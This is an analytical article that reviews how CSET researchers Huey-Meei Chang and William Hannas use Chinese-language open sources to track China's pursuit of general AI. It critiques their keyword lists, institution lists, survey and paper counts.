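# Huey-Meei Chang's open-source methods for monitoring Chinese AI research

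## Who Huey-Meei Chang is and what the reports try to find out

Huey-Meei Chang is a senior specialist in Chinese science and technology at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. Since 2019 she and her colleague William Hannas have written a series of reports on China's research into advanced artificial intelligence. They work from public government plans, laboratory websites, journal articles, lists of research grants, and news. Intelligence agencies call this open-source intelligence, or OSINT, which is unrelated to open-source software.

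According to CSET's profile page *Huey-Meei Chang*, Chang earned a degree in mathematical statistics at National Taipei University and began her career as a data analyst at the Institute of Biomedical Sciences of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy. She later emigrated to the United States and taught Chinese document analysis at government agencies for twelve years before joining CSET.

Hannas is a linguist who spent much of his career in intelligence. According to CSET's profile page *William Hannas*, he started out on submarines and as a codebreaker, then taught Chinese and Korean at Georgetown while monitoring Asian-language publications for the CIA's Open Source Enterprise. He later joined the agency's senior service as an "executive expert for advanced technical projects". He has also written two books on Asian writing systems. The subtitle of one, *How Asian Orthography Curbs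 Creativity*, is relevant to the reports' description of China as better at adapting foreign science than at originating its own.

Crediting Chang with the data and Hannas with the tradecraft would be a guess based on their CVs. An early report by the two, *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (2019), does distinguish their roles, listing Hannas as "author" and Chang as "contributing author" in the acknowledgements. A year later, they thanked three co-authors for particular jobs (scientific advice, help with a survey, and data processing) but didn't specify how they had divided their own work.

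In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas, Chang and colleagues put their question in one line: "who in China is taking what steps toward general artificial intelligence", as far as public sources can show. The question asks for names and activities. How close anybody is to succeeding, or how China compares with its rivals, is a separate matter that they leave open. These are the main publications that bear on it:

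- September 2020: *China AI-Brain Research*, by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, on Chinese efforts to join AI with neuroscience.
- January 2021: *China's STI Operations*, on the state-supported system through which China collects foreign scientific and technical information.
- November 2021: *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, by Hannas and Chang, an article in the journal *PRISM*.
- July 2022: *China's Advanced AI Research*, which sets out the monitoring method in most detail.
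- July 2023: CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a study of scientific papers.
- March 2024: *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, on devices that link brains to computers for purposes other than medicine.
- May 2025: *Wuhan's AI Development*, on one inland city.
- December 2025: CSET's *China's Embodied AI* (2025), on AI built into robots and drones.

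As of July 2026, CSET's page on Chang listed no newer report.

### "General AI" and "AGI"

Most English-language writing on this subject uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually for a machine that can learn any intellectual task a human can. The proposed tests for AGI compare the machine with a human. In the Turing Test it must pass for a person in conversation, and in the Robot College Student Test it must earn a degree.

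Hannas and colleagues reject the term. They argue that comparing AI with humans brings in consciousness, emotion and morality, though a system may need none of these to solve problems in many fields. They also worry that an analyst looking for an artificial human may miss a very capable system that does not resemble one, and may ignore the work of countries "less wedded to anthropomorphic paradigms", among which they count China.

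Their alternative, "general AI", comes from the Chinese term 通用人工智能 (tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng). The first two characters mean "general" and the other four mean "artificial intelligence", so the phrase describes a general sort of AI. In the English phrase "artificial general intelligence", "general" modifies "intelligence", which suggests an artificial copy of something humans already have. After examining hundreds of Chinese documents, the authors conclude that Chinese writers use the term for broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human ability, match it or exceed it. They cite the English name of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and note that the reversed order, 人工通用智能, is far less common. They use "general AI" to mean software that works autonomously and effectively in situations new to it.

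The argument from word order is fairly weak. The authors acknowledge that "artificial general intelligence" is a recognised translation of the same characters, and many Chinese scientists do mean human-level machines. In a 2016 paper that Hannas and colleagues translate, Zeng Yi, Liu Chenglin and Tan Tieniu wrote that brain-inspired research aims to reach and eventually surpass human-level intelligence. A practical argument for the broad definition seems stronger, because nobody can tell from a grant title or a laboratory's home page whether the researchers want a humanlike mind or just a more flexible program.

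The use of the term "AGI" has also changed. In their 2021 article, Hannas and Chang used it in the human-level sense and called it a chimera. A year later they avoided the word where they could, but by December 2025 it had reappeared in the subtitle of the report on embodied AI. Anyone comparing claims from different reports has to check which meaning each one uses.

### Three areas of research

Since nobody knows how general AI will come about, the authors watch more than one route to it. The largest, which Chinese researchers call the mainstream (主流), is machine learning that uses large amounts of data and computing power, including large language models.

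Brain-inspired AI (类脑智能) is harder to define. In the strict sense, which Hannas and colleagues call "strong", researchers describe mathematically what neurons do and run those descriptions on computers. In the loose sense, they imitate a mental skill, such as recalling one thing by association with another, whether or not the algorithm resembles anything in a brain. Hannas and colleagues also include connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, because it supplies the facts that the strict approach needs. Brain-inspired AI is appealing because a brain runs on about 25 watts and learns from few examples, while artificial networks need long training and tend to lose old skills when they acquire new ones.

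Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs, 脑机接口) pass signals directly between a brain and a computer, through electrodes on the scalp or inside the skull. Doctors want them for patients who have lost movement or speech. The authors are interested in a more speculative use, in which a healthy person thinks with the help of a machine. This use relates to another question in the 2022 report, about how China might raise the cognitive power of "agents under its jurisdiction or control", a phrase that covers people as well as programs. It fits less well with a definition of general AI as autonomous software, since a person with an implant is not software.

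The choice of areas also follows Chinese policy. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation AI Development Plan, which set out three stages for China to lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. Hannas and Chang counted 27 uses of the word "brain" in the plan. Two of its eight categories of basic theory concern brain-like computing and combining human and machine intelligence, and its research topics include mathematical models of general AI.

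The plan also mentions building a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势) for China. The authors put great weight on this phrase, connecting it with the idea that AI could design better AI, so that a country with a slight lead would extend it until nobody could catch up. In 2021 they presented this connection as their own interpretation ("which to us invokes"). In 2022 they made a stronger claim, that official proclamations including the plan declare an intent to gain the advantage "through general AI". But the sentence they quote from the plan is about AI development as a whole, and "first-mover advantage" is ordinary business language. The phrase is good evidence that the Chinese state wants to be early, but weak evidence that it had runaway self-improvement in mind in 2017.

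### What counts as evidence

People who monitor nuclear weapons programmes know roughly what a bomb requires. Hannas and colleagues concede that for general AI there is no consensus on the goal, no precedent and no measure of progress, so they look for statements of intent and for activity that plausibly leads towards it.

The reports list a wide range of possible warning signs. Some are obvious, such as bigger budgets, concentrations of computing power, AGI seminars and the recruitment of specialists from abroad. Others are less direct, such as a sudden rise in articles that define "intelligence", growth in the breeding of laboratory monkeys, or the disappearance of a prominent researcher from view. A separate list gives search terms in both languages, which the authors intend to keep between 100 and 200 entries. It includes "recursive self-improvement" and "whole brain emulation", as well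 as "common sense", "imagination" and "parameter".

A search for 参数 ("parameter") will match a huge number of papers unrelated to general AI. A few entries look like mistakes. The list translates "architecture search", a method for designing neural networks, as 建筑搜索, but 建筑 means the architecture of buildings. It also includes "relative strength index", a gauge used by stock traders, apparently because it shares the initials RSI with recursive self-improvement. The report calls the lists a first attempt and asks experts to improve them, so these mistakes don't invalidate the method, but they show why a keyword match can only be a reason to read the paper.

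The bigger difficulty is that a wide definition makes it easy to conclude that a laboratory is pursuing general AI. Transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one field to another, is on the list of abilities that general AI would need, but it is also a routine topic in machine learning worldwide. A laboratory that publishes on it may be pursuing general AI or may want a better image classifier. A director's public statement that the laboratory is building general AI is much better evidence of intent, though not of competence. Even with a wide definition, the authors acknowledge that they may have missed something important in a provincial laboratory or "hiding in plain sight".

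### The sources

Each kind of source helps answer a different part of the question. State plans show what officials want and are likely to fund. Institutes and companies describe their staff, laboratories and aims on their websites, though they tend to exaggerate. Scientists' biographies are useful because senior people in China often hold several posts at once, so a single CV can connect a university, a hospital and a start-up that never mention one another.

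Hannas and colleagues started their list of names with the Chinese presenters at AGI conferences from 2009 onward, and noted their affiliations. They searched the web for scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes and used the domains of their email addresses to confirm where they worked. Automated feeds supply news. Grant records show where the money goes and sometimes how the state divides up a field. Hannas and Chang found that in January 2018 the National Natural Science Foundation, the main source of state grants to individual scholars, created nine funding codes for AI inspired by cognition and neuroscience. Analysts can use these codes, such as F060709 for BCIs and neural engineering, to sort the grants.

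The central source for scientific papers is China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI, 中国知网), a very large Chinese database. East View's *Tracking Chinese AI Research through CNKI* puts the database's AI holdings at nearly 167,000 journal articles, 27,000 theses and 37,000 Chinese patents, plus conference papers and newspaper articles. It also warns that Chinese sources may remove data once they realise that foreigners are using it. East View sells access to CNKI in the United States and supplies it to CSET, so its claim that the database holds nearly all of China's academic output is partly advertising. The theses and patents are still valuable because they can record work that never reaches an international journal.

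### Why the sources have to be Chinese

Hannas and colleagues write that nobody can track Chinese science and technology without Chinese-language sources, and that most of the good material is behind what frustrated analysts call the "soft encryption" of the Chinese script.

One case in the reports shows how an English-only search can miss a company. In December 2021 Lu Baoliang, who co-directs a brain-computer interface (BCI) centre at a Shanghai hospital, founded a BCI company with the video game maker miHoYo. The company, 零唯一思 (Língwéiyīsī), had no English name when the case was written up.

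An organization's English name sometimes differs from its Chinese one. A joint venture in Guangzhou calls itself South China Brain-computer Interface Technology in English, but its Chinese name contains 脑控, which the authors translate as "Brain Control" and which they think the English name avoids. Chinese engineers commonly use 脑控 for things that a brain controls, such as a wheelchair. This innocent reading is at least as likely as the sinister one, so analysts need to interpret the Chinese name as well as find it.

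Publication counts offer a check on the argument. CSET's *Counting AI Research* compared trends in AI publications with and without data from CNKI. According to CSET's 2022 summary, the comparison showed that China's lead in research output is larger than many English-language sources suggest. This gap in coverage affects widely available figures such as Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which carries a warning that its counts cover only papers with an English title or abstract and omit many Chinese journals.

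The difference is starker in military and police research, where CSET found that 93 percent of the AI papers by members of China's security forces were in Chinese. A search of the mostly English databases for 2010 to 2020 found no AI papers from the Strategic Support Force or the Equipment Development Department, two bodies that matter to the army's AI work. Their few AI papers are in CNKI.

All of this evidence has ties to CSET or to Chang. Our World in Data takes its numbers from CSET, and Daniel Chou, who wrote the security-forces analysis, co-wrote several of the reports by Hannas and Chang and thanks them for the idea. Still, the counts are simple, and someone else with access to the databases could repeat them.

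They also show where the argument weakens. In 2018, the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to the military, published slightly more AI papers outside CNKI (3,802) than in it (3,781). At the 2020 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading English-language conference, about half of the accepted papers had at least one author at a Chinese institution, by Hannas and Chang's count. Even statements of intent sometimes appear in English. Of the six papers from 2016 that the authors treat as the founding documents of Chinese brain-inspired AI, two appeared in English-language journals, and one of those, in *Neuron*, lists "making a general AI" as a grand challenge.

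## Identifying institutions and scientists that say they seek general AI

In July 2022 Hannas and colleagues published a "seed list" of 30 entries, ten for each of their three research areas. They chose organisations by their declarations of intent on Chinese websites they judged reliable, as well as by professional status, accomplishments, and published research. They don't explain how they weighted these four criteria or whether an entry had to meet all of them. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) appears twice, so the list covers 29 organisations.

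Some of the listed institutions have said that they seek general AI. Horizon Robotics, a Beijing company that makes chips for cars, opened a "General AI Lab" in Silicon Valley in 2018, and its job advertisements gave the mission as building AGI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) has the goal in its name and planned to employ a thousand researchers. Other institutions are listed on weaker evidence. Bohai University is included because of Liu Kai, who teaches in its education college and chairs sessions of China's annual AGI conference. The brain-computer interface centre at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai works on depression and similar illnesses. Its entry doesn't mention general AI, although the centre's co-director has written on the subject elsewhere.

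The summary boxes nevertheless call all the listed organisations "Major Chinese entities pursuing general AI". The running text describes their research as a precursor to general AI, which is a more accurate account of what the list shows.

Chang and co-authors then used the list to start a database of organisations and people. They added the conference speakers and institute scientists they had already collected, plus authors whose papers in CNKI matched a small set of the safest search terms. They recorded organisations down to single laboratories and university departments. Analysts also have to decide whether two differently written names belong to the same person or institute, a step called entity resolution. Once the data are clean, they can map who works near, writes with or cites whom. Because every entry comes from AGI conferences, brain-inspired institutes or related keywords, the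 database can show that a scientist has links to such work, but not whether those links are unusual.

### Xiamen University

Hannas and colleagues present one of their searches as a success. In 2008 Hugo de Garis, an early advocate of AGI, began an "artificial brain" project with about 20 people at Xiamen University, on China's south-east coast. It ended around 2011. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, surveyed the world's AGI projects in 2017 and took Xiamen off his list, and an update in 2020 didn't restore it. In 2021 Hannas and colleagues searched their database and the web to see whether anything had survived. Their clues vary a lot in strength as evidence of an AGI programme:

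| Clue | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A revived AI institute with unusually many tenure-track posts, working on machine vision, pattern recognition and "hybrid intelligence" | Weak | The university is investing in AI, but most of these are standard topics |
| Partnerships with Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei | Very weak | Companies this large need university partners for many ordinary products |
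| Joint papers: 93 with Tencent, 46 with Huawei, 24 with Baidu, 16 with CASIA, 11 with Alibaba | Very weak | The authors themselves say that these show collaboration networks only |
| Professor Ji Rongrong calls solving "catastrophic forgetting" the key to AGI | Weak | He has AGI in mind, but any engineer would like networks that don't forget |
| The institute and Tencent announce that "multi-modal fusion", an institute speciality, will lead to AGI | Moderate | It connects the institute's own work with the goal, though the cited source is a blog post |
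| Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, is a visiting professor | Weak to moderate | A visiting title may involve little work, but he has published often with Xiamen researchers |
| Jiang Min, a member of de Garis's team, writes with Goertzel and works on AGI | Good | This is AGI research, by one professor in another school of the university |
| A humanities dean and colleagues present slides on how to define AGI | Weak | It shows interest in the concept |
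| A paper in *Science* on brain-like signal processing with fluids | Almost none | It concerns hardware for connecting neurons with computers |
| Five of de Garis's team still have posts | Weak | People often stay after a project ends |
| AGI-themed papers recover after the project closes | Moderate | Somebody kept publishing, though the yearly numbers are small |

A clue is evidence that a university has an AGI programme only if it turns up more often at universities with such a programme than at those without one. If nine in ten universities with a programme work with Tencent, and so do eight in ten comparable universities without one, finding the partnership raises the odds of a programme by a factor of only 9/8. Adding more clues of this kind doesn't help much, especially when they overlap, as they do in the table, where Jiang Min accounts for one row and part of two others.

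The paper acknowledges that it "did not turn up a 'hot' AGI research program" at Xiamen University, but calls this "likely a distinction without a difference" because the university is moving back towards AGI research, "if it ever left it". That goes too far. The evidence suggests that a few people at Xiamen work on AGI and that others talk about it. A programme would also have money and direction, and a government would have more reason to worry about it.

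It is also hard to think of a finding that would have counted against them. They describe the fall in papers after the project closed as temporary, and add that it concerned "(overt)" research. Their warning signs include the disappearance of researchers or lines of research, so an absence of papers could also have looked suspicious. A fairer test would have been to run the same searches on several universities of similar size with no history of AGI research. If those had as many partnerships, quotable statements from professors and joint papers with Tencent, most of the Xiamen clues would not be evidence of AGI research. A grant or budget that mentioned general AI would have been good evidence of it.

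### What Chinese scientists expect

Between January and March 2020, Hannas and colleagues also sent a 42-question online survey to nearly 850 Chinese researchers. They classed 390 of these as specialists in brain-inspired AI and 452 as generalists in AI or neuroscience. Only 49 people completed the survey, a response rate of 5.8 percent. The reminders went out during the Spring Festival holiday, and the survey coincided with the outbreak of COVID-19.

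One question was whether brain-inspired AI research will lead to AGI, "meaning human-equivalent intelligence or better", and respondents could answer "don't know". Seventy-four percent said yes, which works out at 36 people (20 of the 24 specialists and 16 of the 25 generalists). Of those, 63 percent thought AGI was more than ten years away.

With a random sample of 49, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way, so the finding of a majority would still be fairly reliable. The 94 percent who didn't respond are a bigger problem, since researchers who find the subject exciting were probably more likely to answer. The question also included no deadline and didn't cover what respondents were trying to build. A neuroscientist who maps the visual system of monkeys could answer yes without having any plans for AGI.

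Chang and co-authors called the survey exploratory in 2020. Two years later they repeated the 74 percent figure without the sample size or response rate. They compared it with an international survey of machine learning researchers by Katja Grace and others, in which the median forecast for human-level machine intelligence was 28 years among respondents from China and 76 years among those from the United States. They acknowledged that the data were "indeterminate", but found it hard to deny that Chinese scientists contemplate general AI arriving relatively early. The international survey offers some support for that, though neither survey shows what Chinese laboratories are doing.

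The 2022 report also quotes 11 scientists, and these quotations also vary in quality as evidence. Xu Bo, the director of CASIA, described autonomous evolution, which his institute studies, as "a bridge from weak artificial intelligence to general artificial intelligence". This is useful evidence because he connects the goal with work he controls. Zhu Songchun, who runs BIGAI, said that general AI research aims to create agents that perceive, decide, learn and cooperate by themselves. The report also cites Zeng Yi, a CASIA researcher known for his work on AI safety, as "on record backing" general AI. But Zeng said that "a certain general ability" may make a system more robust in situations its designers didn't expect, which many people with no interest in AGI would accept.

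### Language models and robots

Two reports from 2025 use the same kinds of evidence on more specific questions. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* whether Chinese scientists think large language models can reach general AI, which the report defines as matching or exceeding most human cognitive skills. They collected statements from the heads of leading institutes and found a lot of doubt. Zhu Songchun compared China's achievements in language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

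Zhu founded BIGAI on the premise that language models are a dead end, so he has an interest in criticizing them. Tang Jie's doubts carry more weight because he founded Zhipu, a company that builds language models, and thinks that making them larger still has a long way to go. But he also said that scale alone doesn't guarantee general AI, and that studying the brain may help.

This time the team checked the statements against papers. They searched for work since 2021 that combined general AI with language models, and found 35 papers in CSET's collection and 43 more on the web. The lead analyst discarded 15 of the 78 as off topic. A subject-matter expert reviewed the other 63 and picked 24 as examples of research on the models' shortcomings. Tang, Zhu, Xu and Zeng, who had complained of these shortcomings, are among the co-authors.

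The check doesn't measure how common their view is, because the search began with papers that mention both subjects and an expert then chose the examples. Several of the 24 examples also look like ordinary efforts to improve language models, such as a paper on more efficient fine-tuning, and working on such improvements doesn't imply wanting to replace the models.

In a December 2025 CSET report, Hannas, Chang and two co-authors argue that China treats embodied AI, which learns by acting in the world, as a path to AGI. The scientists' statements support this argument well. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University titled an article "Embodied Intelligence Drives the Realization of AGI", and Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin called embodiment either an essential path to AGI or part of its definition.

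There is less evidence from policy. The report's timeline has 17 entries from May 2023 to October 2025, and only five are described as mentioning AGI or general AI. Two are city plans, from Beijing and Shanghai, and two are conferences. The fifth is a guide from China's National Library of Standards for grading embodied systems, with AGI as the last stage. The rest is mostly about robots, sensors and industry. Beijing's plan of February 2025, for example, aims for 10,000 robots and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan.

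Chang and her co-authors also counted papers on embodied AI. Tsinghua led with 43 between January 2022 and September 2025, and output peaked in spring 2025. These counts measure interest in embodied AI, whether or not the goal is general AI. The co-authors acknowledge that the research may speed up AGI or "simply lead to greater functionality for robots".

### Whether AGI is a national aim

By 2025 the question had become a public argument. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote op-eds that contrasted America's focus on AGI with China's success in putting AI to use. In an op-ed for CSET, Hannas and Chang agreed with the criticism of America but wrote that China has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". They said China pursues both goals at once and backs several routes to AGI.

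City governments name general AI as a goal. Beijing's May 2023 measures have "general artificial intelligence" in the title and call for "new paths" to it, including brain-inspired and embodied AI. The central government's position is less clear. *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), a briefing by the consultancy Sinolytics, notes that China has not officially made AGI a national goal, though the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, discussed it in April 2023. The 2022 report cites 13 occasions when Xi Jinping publicly supported AI, but the remarks it quotes are about AI as a whole or mapping the brain.

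In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI and to integrate it deeply with industry. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* takes his remarks as a sign that adoption comes before AGI, but Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, calls them "a tacit endorsement of AGI". Johnson, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, makes the fullest case that AGI is a national aim, citing evidence from the 2017 plan, local programmes and the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025. Much like Hannas and Chang, he argues that Beijing treats frontier research and wide use of AI as mutually reinforcing.

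Some of Johnson's inferences depend on a generous reading of "general". At a meeting in June 2025, China's industry ministry told officials to plan for "general large models and industry-specific large models". Johnson concludes from this that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. The phrase doesn't support that conclusion, because 通用 ("general") here means general-purpose, as opposed to made for steelworks or hospitals.

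Hannas and Chang have taken more than one position on what 通用人工智能 means. In their January 2025 report, they agreed with a note from the Centre for the Governance of AI that it can mean AGI, general AI or "general-purpose" AI, depending on context. In *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with Mercy Kuo for *The Diplomat*, they said that their team had studied thousands of documents and found the Chinese and English terms "used interchangeably", and that they wanted to "put that issue to rest". This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 report, which based its choice of "general AI" on the difference between the terms. Scientists who write "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese probably do use the terms interchangeably, but probably not every official who uses the phrase does.

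Companies also have a good financial reason to call their products general AI. Anhui province had a three-year plan for "general AI", and a national competition held there in December 2023 drew more than 300 teams and offered winners financing and, in some cases, large subsidies. Jennifer Wang, the neuroscientist who assessed the research for the 2020 report, had already seen something similar. She wrote that when the state called for brain-inspired research in 2016, the more provincial institutes took the extra funding and continued their earlier work. She also described a core of scientists, mostly in Beijing and Shanghai, whose interest was real.

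Company founders who say they seek AGI may mean it and also be promoting their companies. In a February 2026 newsletter, reproduced on the website Personal Learnings, the analyst Kyle Chan collected statements from the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba that they are working towards AGI. Moonshot's founder said he had named the company after that ambition. MiniMax had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, where stating such an ambition may appeal to investors.

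Chan still sees a difference between the countries, which the host of Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026) summed up as a contrast between China's integration of AI and America's push for AGI. In The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge calls the story of a race misleading and argues that China puts long-term development first. An anonymous writer in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* points to a meeting between DeepSeek's founder and Premier Li Qiang about the government's 2025 work report. The published report promised wider application of large models, and the writer joked that "AI+" means AI plus "literally anything but AGI".

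Studies of embodied AI rank the aims similarly. *Embodied AI*, a report by Wendy Chang, Arcesati and Junusova (2026) for the German institute MERICS, lists the benefits Chinese policymakers see as growth, economic and military power, and "possibly" AGI. Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025), in *Embodied AI*, write that success could help with a sluggish economy and an ageing population, and then "in theory" put China ahead in a race to AGI.

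Most of this disagreement is about priorities. Hannas and Chang can accept that applications come first and still maintain that the state funds AGI research, which the city plans and BIGAI are enough to support. They are less convincing when they treat AGI as a settled goal of the whole state, because that goal rarely appears in central government documents.

Xi's views on AGI have little bearing on the method. The list of institutions could be accurate whether Xi wants AGI or cares only about factories, and Xiamen would be a weak case either way. The objections to the method are narrower. A search for AGI will find people who mention AGI, there is no comparison group, and the people quoted often benefit from sounding ambitious.

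In a 2024 interview with Kuo, Huey-Meei Chang called the 2017 plan "aspirational" but said that such ambitions guide funding. She said that she and her colleagues pick out areas of research based on statements from credible practitioners, the quality of their work, and visible investment. BIGAI has at least the statements and the investment. Xiamen has some statements and a new institute, but there is little evidence that the investment is for general AI.

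## Testing the claims against scientific papers

Anyone can say they are working towards general AI, so Hannas and Chang then checked what Chinese scientists publish. With the neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber and the data scientist Daniel Chou, they collected 850 papers by authors at Chinese institutions, nearly all from 2018 to 2022. In their study, which CSET published in July 2023, they concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are "genuine and must be taken seriously".

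An earlier attempt, for a 2020 report by Hannas and colleagues, relied mostly on keywords. They searched CNKI for papers from 2010 to 2019. The first search returned about 22,000 documents, and stricter searches and checks by hand left 561 on brain-inspired AI. They then sorted the papers' own keywords into ten hard problems, such as planning and episodic memory (the recall of personal experiences), and discarded papers whose keywords were too general to sort. They took the remaining 352 as rough proof that Chinese scientists were addressing these problems, but saw no sign of an imminent breakthrough in AGI.

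The search terms are in an appendix, so anyone with access to CNKI could repeat much of this. But a keyword match shows only a paper's subject. The yearly number of papers on brain-inspired AI rose from 58 in 2015 to 102 in 2016, when the state called for such research, and some of the increase may be old work under a new label. The sample also left out papers in English. The authors did not search for other work by the same scientists, a step they estimate usually doubles a collection.

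### How the authors chose 850 papers

The 2023 method has eight steps. Analysts write search terms in both languages, run them on the web and in databases, and have an expert remove irrelevant results. They use the remaining papers to find more, then merge everything and match the names of people and institutions. Finally, they and an expert assess the content, and they identify the leading people and institutions and judge where the field is going.

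The search terms covered 12 topics, from memory and reasoning to artificial emotion and brain-like chips. The first searches found around 500 papers. The authors dropped pure neuroscience and set most papers on brain-computer interfaces aside for a later study. They kept ordinary machine learning papers that were only loosely brain-inspired, and justified this in an endnote with Deng Xiaoping's remark that a cat's colour doesn't matter as long as it catches mice. They also excluded thousands of papers on subjects such as self-driving cars and drones because the technology was routine.

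Next they picked out the papers whose authors were worth searching by name. A paper needed three points. The expert's approval earned two, and a paper could earn one more for each of four other things: a journal in the top half of CNKI's rankings, national funding, citations in the top half, and downloads in the top half. The authors adjusted citations and downloads for the paper's age. Three invented papers show how the rule works:

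| Paper | Expert | Journal | Funding | Citations | Downloads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular paper on episodic memory | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 (passes) |
| A solid paper on image recognition that the expert finds unremarkable | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 (passes) |
| An original paper from a little-known laboratory | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (fails) |

If the four one-point tests were independent coin tosses, 15 in 16 papers with the expert's approval would pass, compared with 5 in 16 papers without it. The real gap is probably smaller, because papers in good journals also tend to get more citations and downloads.

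The authors kept papers that failed in the collection but didn't look for other work by the people who wrote them. They describe this rule as a way to save time, and it is sensible for finding the main figures in a field. It is less suitable for early warning, because an analyst would most want to follow up papers like the third one in the table.

About a third of the papers passed, and searching for their authors added about 130 more, for a total of 506. The team then searched for papers by leading scientists identified in its earlier research, and used CNKI's subject codes, grant codes, institute websites, conference papers and English-language journals. After removing more papers, the team had 850.

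### Matching names to people

The English-language papers were the most difficult to work with because they romanise Chinese names. In Chinese, the name of BIGAI's director, 朱松纯, is unambiguous. An English-language journal may print it as "Zhu Songchun", "Zhu, S.C." or just "Zhu, S.", which could refer to many people. Even the full romanised name loses information, because it usually omits tones and many characters share a sound. The syllables *yi* and *shi* can each stand for dozens of characters. Spelling also varies. Hannas and colleagues note that the surname of Lu Baoliang (吕宝粮) sometimes appears as "Lv".

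The 2023 study could not match 30 percent of the first authors' romanised names in English-language papers to Chinese characters, although Hannas had written a book on the problem. Without the characters, analysts may merge two people called "Zhu, S." into one unusually productive scientist, or fail to connect "Zhu, S." with 朱松纯, which would count one scientist twice and might hide a leading figure. Affiliations help to tell people apart, but less so when a scientist has several posts and lists different ones on different papers.

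### The results

The 850 papers have more than 2,000 authors. The team recorded three or four per paper, which gave 1,760 Chinese names, and concluded that China has a broad base of talent in advanced AI. But only 245 of those people appear on more than one paper. The other 86 percent may include many who wrote one paper that fitted the topics and otherwise work on something else. Ten people have seven or more papers, including Xu Bo and Zeng Yi of CASIA.

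Peking University has the most papers (153), followed by CASIA (152), Tsinghua University (139) and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (104). BIGAI, which opened only in 2020, is ninth with 39. Sixty-six papers list an affiliation with an American institution. UCLA is mentioned 28 times, which the authors attribute to Zhu Songchun, who ran a research centre there until 2020.

The authors then checked the papers for the 20 mainstream and brain-inspired AI institutions on their 2022 list. Seventeen appeared, averaging 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. They say this affirms "the validity of the earlier selections".

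The comparison is less impressive than it looks because CASIA and BIGAI account for 191 of the roughly 428 papers behind the higher average. Without them, it drops to about 16. The lower average includes hundreds of institutions with only one or two papers, so large, well-known institutes would exceed it on almost any subject. As with Xiamen, the comparison should have been with institutions of similar size, or at least with each institute's total AI output. CASIA and BIGAI are also the only two of the 12 leading institutions among the 20.

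The study's claim that five Beijing institutions account for 587 papers, or 70 percent of the collection, also needs correcting. The figure of 587 is the sum of the five institutions' totals, but a paper counts once for every institution its authors list. Xu Bo, for example, directs CASIA and is also a dean at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so a paper that gives both posts counts twice. The totals for all 12 leading institutions add up to 883, more than the number of papers in the study.

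If every paper from that university also listed CASIA, and every BIGAI paper also listed Peking University, the five would account for at most 444 papers, or 52 percent. Beijing would probably still come first, but its actual share is unknown. The authors could find it by counting each paper in their spreadsheet only once.

### Why the confirmation is only partly independent

The authors point out that the ten most frequent names had already come up in their earlier research and treat this as further support for China's claims. But they had searched for leading scientists from that research by name. They had also taken papers from institute websites and from two English-language journals that CASIA publishes, which probably helped CASIA reach second place. To test the earlier list properly, they would have to remove the papers that came from these searches and count again.

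A paper still had to be on a relevant topic, so the result isn't entirely circular. Three institutions failed the test. Two were neuroscience centres whose papers used AI only in a supporting role. The third was Horizon Robotics, whose job advertisements were among the clearest statements of intent on the list. The authors describe it as a smaller operation, and a chip company may also have little reason to publish.

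The papers are weaker evidence of intent than the authors suggest. They show that Chinese scientists work on all 12 topics, but American and German scientists very likely do too. The authors attribute part of the large number of pattern recognition papers to advanced work such as face and emotion recognition, which has obvious uses in surveillance. Only 61 papers discuss AGI itself without addressing one of the 12 topics.

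The collection also can't measure scale. Its 850 papers are very few compared with CNKI's holdings on AI, but the authors were looking for good examples, not every relevant paper. They judge quality by their own assessment of the papers' "exploratory depth" and by China's presence at leading conferences. They published no ratings that another expert could check.

They also had no comparison country. Ynetnews' *China takes the lead in AI research, prompting concerns over global competition* cited the 850 papers as evidence that China was ahead of the United States, although nobody had counted the American papers.

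### Two experts instead of one

For their March 2024 study of brain-computer interfaces, Hannas and colleagues had Riesenhuber and Jennifer Wang judge the papers separately. A paper was relevant if it showed a current or potential use of BCIs to enhance cognition, beyond restoring a lost function. The collection grew in stages:

| Stage | Papers found | Papers kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, 2020–2022 | 1,562 | 106 | 106 |
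| Papers gathered separately | 35 | 35 | 141 |
| Search for co-authors | 473 | 370 | 511 |
| Search for further co-authors and cited papers | 244 | 173 | 684 |
| Search for Chinese-language work by 30 leading authors | 25 | 25 | 709 |
| Final review by the experts | – | 46 removed | 663 |

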